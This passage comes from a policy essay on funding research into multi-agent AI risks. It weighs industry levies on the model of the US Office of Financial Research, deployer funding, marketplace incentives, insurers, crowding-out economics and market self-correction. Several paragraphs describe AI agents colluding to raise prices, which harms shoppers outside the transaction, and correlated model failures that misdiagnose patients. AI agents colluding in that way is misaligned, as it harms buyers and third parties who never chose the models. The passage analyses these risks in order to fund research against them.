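The US Office of Financial Research is a closer match. Congress created it in 2010, after a financial crisis in which losses spread from firm to firm, to study risks to the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve paid for the first two years. After that, the money came from assessments on the largest bank holding companies, initially those with at least $50 billion in assets, and on certain other financial firms the Federal Reserve supervised. Larger firms paid more. The office is part of the Treasury and can subpoena data from financial companies.

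This arrangement separates paying for research from choosing it, and provides access as well as money. An AI version could require developers to supply models and records to a neutral test site and charge them for its upkeep. But it would face harder problems. Banks already reported a great deal to their regulators in standard form. No comparable records exist for AI agents, and deployers hold many of the records that do exist. A developer can also serve customers from abroad or publish a model that others run, whereas large banks are tied to the countries where they are licensed.

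A levy also doesn't guarantee political independence. In 2018 the Treasury made deep cuts to the office's staff, even though assessments on financial firms paid their salaries. An AI research office would need legal protection for its budget and its right to publish, as well as a source of money outside general taxes.

### Deployers, marketplaces and insurers

Companies that use AI agents bear some of the losses directly, so they may not need much persuading to fund the research. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues report that the bank reviewed the design but didn't influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. A survey costs much less than a long series of experiments, but the example shows that a deployer will sometimes pay for research its competitors can read.

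Most deployers are too small to fund much more of this research alone. A bank with 1% of all the agents might save only 1% of the losses that fall on deployers. Deployers could also contribute their instructions and message logs, which are more valuable than money because outside researchers can't buy them.

A marketplace sees how every seller's agent behaves, so it is well placed to detect collusion, but it may not want to. Suppose it takes a percentage of sales, and collusion raises prices by 10%. If the number of items sold falls by 5%, sales revenue rises by 4.5% and the marketplace earns more. If the number sold falls by 15%, revenue drops by 6.5% and the marketplace has good reason to act. A marketplace with few rivals is more likely to gain from collusion, since its buyers have fewer other places to shop. Some marketplaces, including Amazon, also develop their own models and would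 not be neutral judges of their sellers' agents.

Insurers have a stronger motive to pay for this research when failures are correlated. An insurer might cover 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure costing $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%. If all the companies' systems fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but a $1 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer, so it has good reason to find out how alike different developers' models are.

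American car insurers have financed similar work since 1959 through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests different manufacturers' cars and publishes the results. Pooling the cost keeps insurers from waiting for one another to pay, and the institute can buy the cars without asking the manufacturers. Insurers could test publicly available AI models in the same way. The comparison is weaker when harm depends on a combination of agents, because there may be no single product to rate.

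Saeri and colleagues mention mandatory insurance as one way to make developers bear costs that now fall on the public. It would also give insurers more reason to pay for research. But insurers only cover losses that people claim for, and shoppers who pay a few cents too much because of collusion rarely file a claim, so insurers would have little reason to look for collusion.

### Whether outside money replaces private money

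Public or philanthropic money achieves less if developers respond by spending less themselves. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) model this response in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*. Suppose a government taxes contributors to a public good, takes no more from each than they were giving, and spends the money on the same good. Each contributor reduces their gift by exactly the amount of the tax, so the total stays the same. If the government also taxes people who were giving nothing, the total rises.

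The same effect appears in the earlier model, where the largest developer spends $640,000 on research and the others spend nothing. Because the developer cares only about total spending, it responds to a $500,000 foundation grant by cutting its own budget to $140,000, and no extra research takes place. But a $10 million grant can displace at most the developer's $640,000, so total spending rises by $9.36 million and the harm averted rises from $16 million to about $63 million. Crowding out is therefore a serious objection to small grants for research that developers already do, but a minor one to large grants for research they neglect.

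Published experiments suggest that tests with rivals' agents are neglected, so a funder who pays only to include those agents displaces very little other funding. The philanthropic-fit criterion also limits displacement if reviewers apply it strictly.

Outside money can increase private spending. If a public testbed made every research dollar twice as effective, the largest developer in the same model would double its own budget to $1.28 million, because the next dollar would prevent more harm. This is a good argument for putting testbeds first among the call's priorities.

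A more fundamental objection is that none of this money may be necessary, because commerce between agents will pay for its own safety. Businesses won't let agents spend their money if other agents regularly cheat them. Whoever can offer secure payments, verified identities or protection against false information will find customers, just as card companies profit from making it safe to buy from strangers. On this view, the research is missing mainly because there isn't much trade between agents yet. The sponsors of the multi-agent call acknowledge that in most present uses, a team of agents works for a single party, and they expect market forces to solve some of the problems.

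The objection is convincing for harms that fall on the parties to a transaction. A traveller whose agent books the wrong flight will complain or switch to another product, and a company that prevents such errors can charge for doing so. The objection is much weaker for harms to people outside the transaction. More trade between agents would give sellers more chances to collude, and when two hospitals' models misdiagnose a patient in the same way, the patient didn't choose either model.

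Even where companies would eventually pay for research, they tend to wait until customers have lost money and can see what went wrong. Early public research could prevent some of those losses, and funders could then withdraw as companies take over. Funders should review each topic every year or two. Research on fraud between agents might soon need no grants, while research on collusion would probably need them for as long as sellers profit from it.
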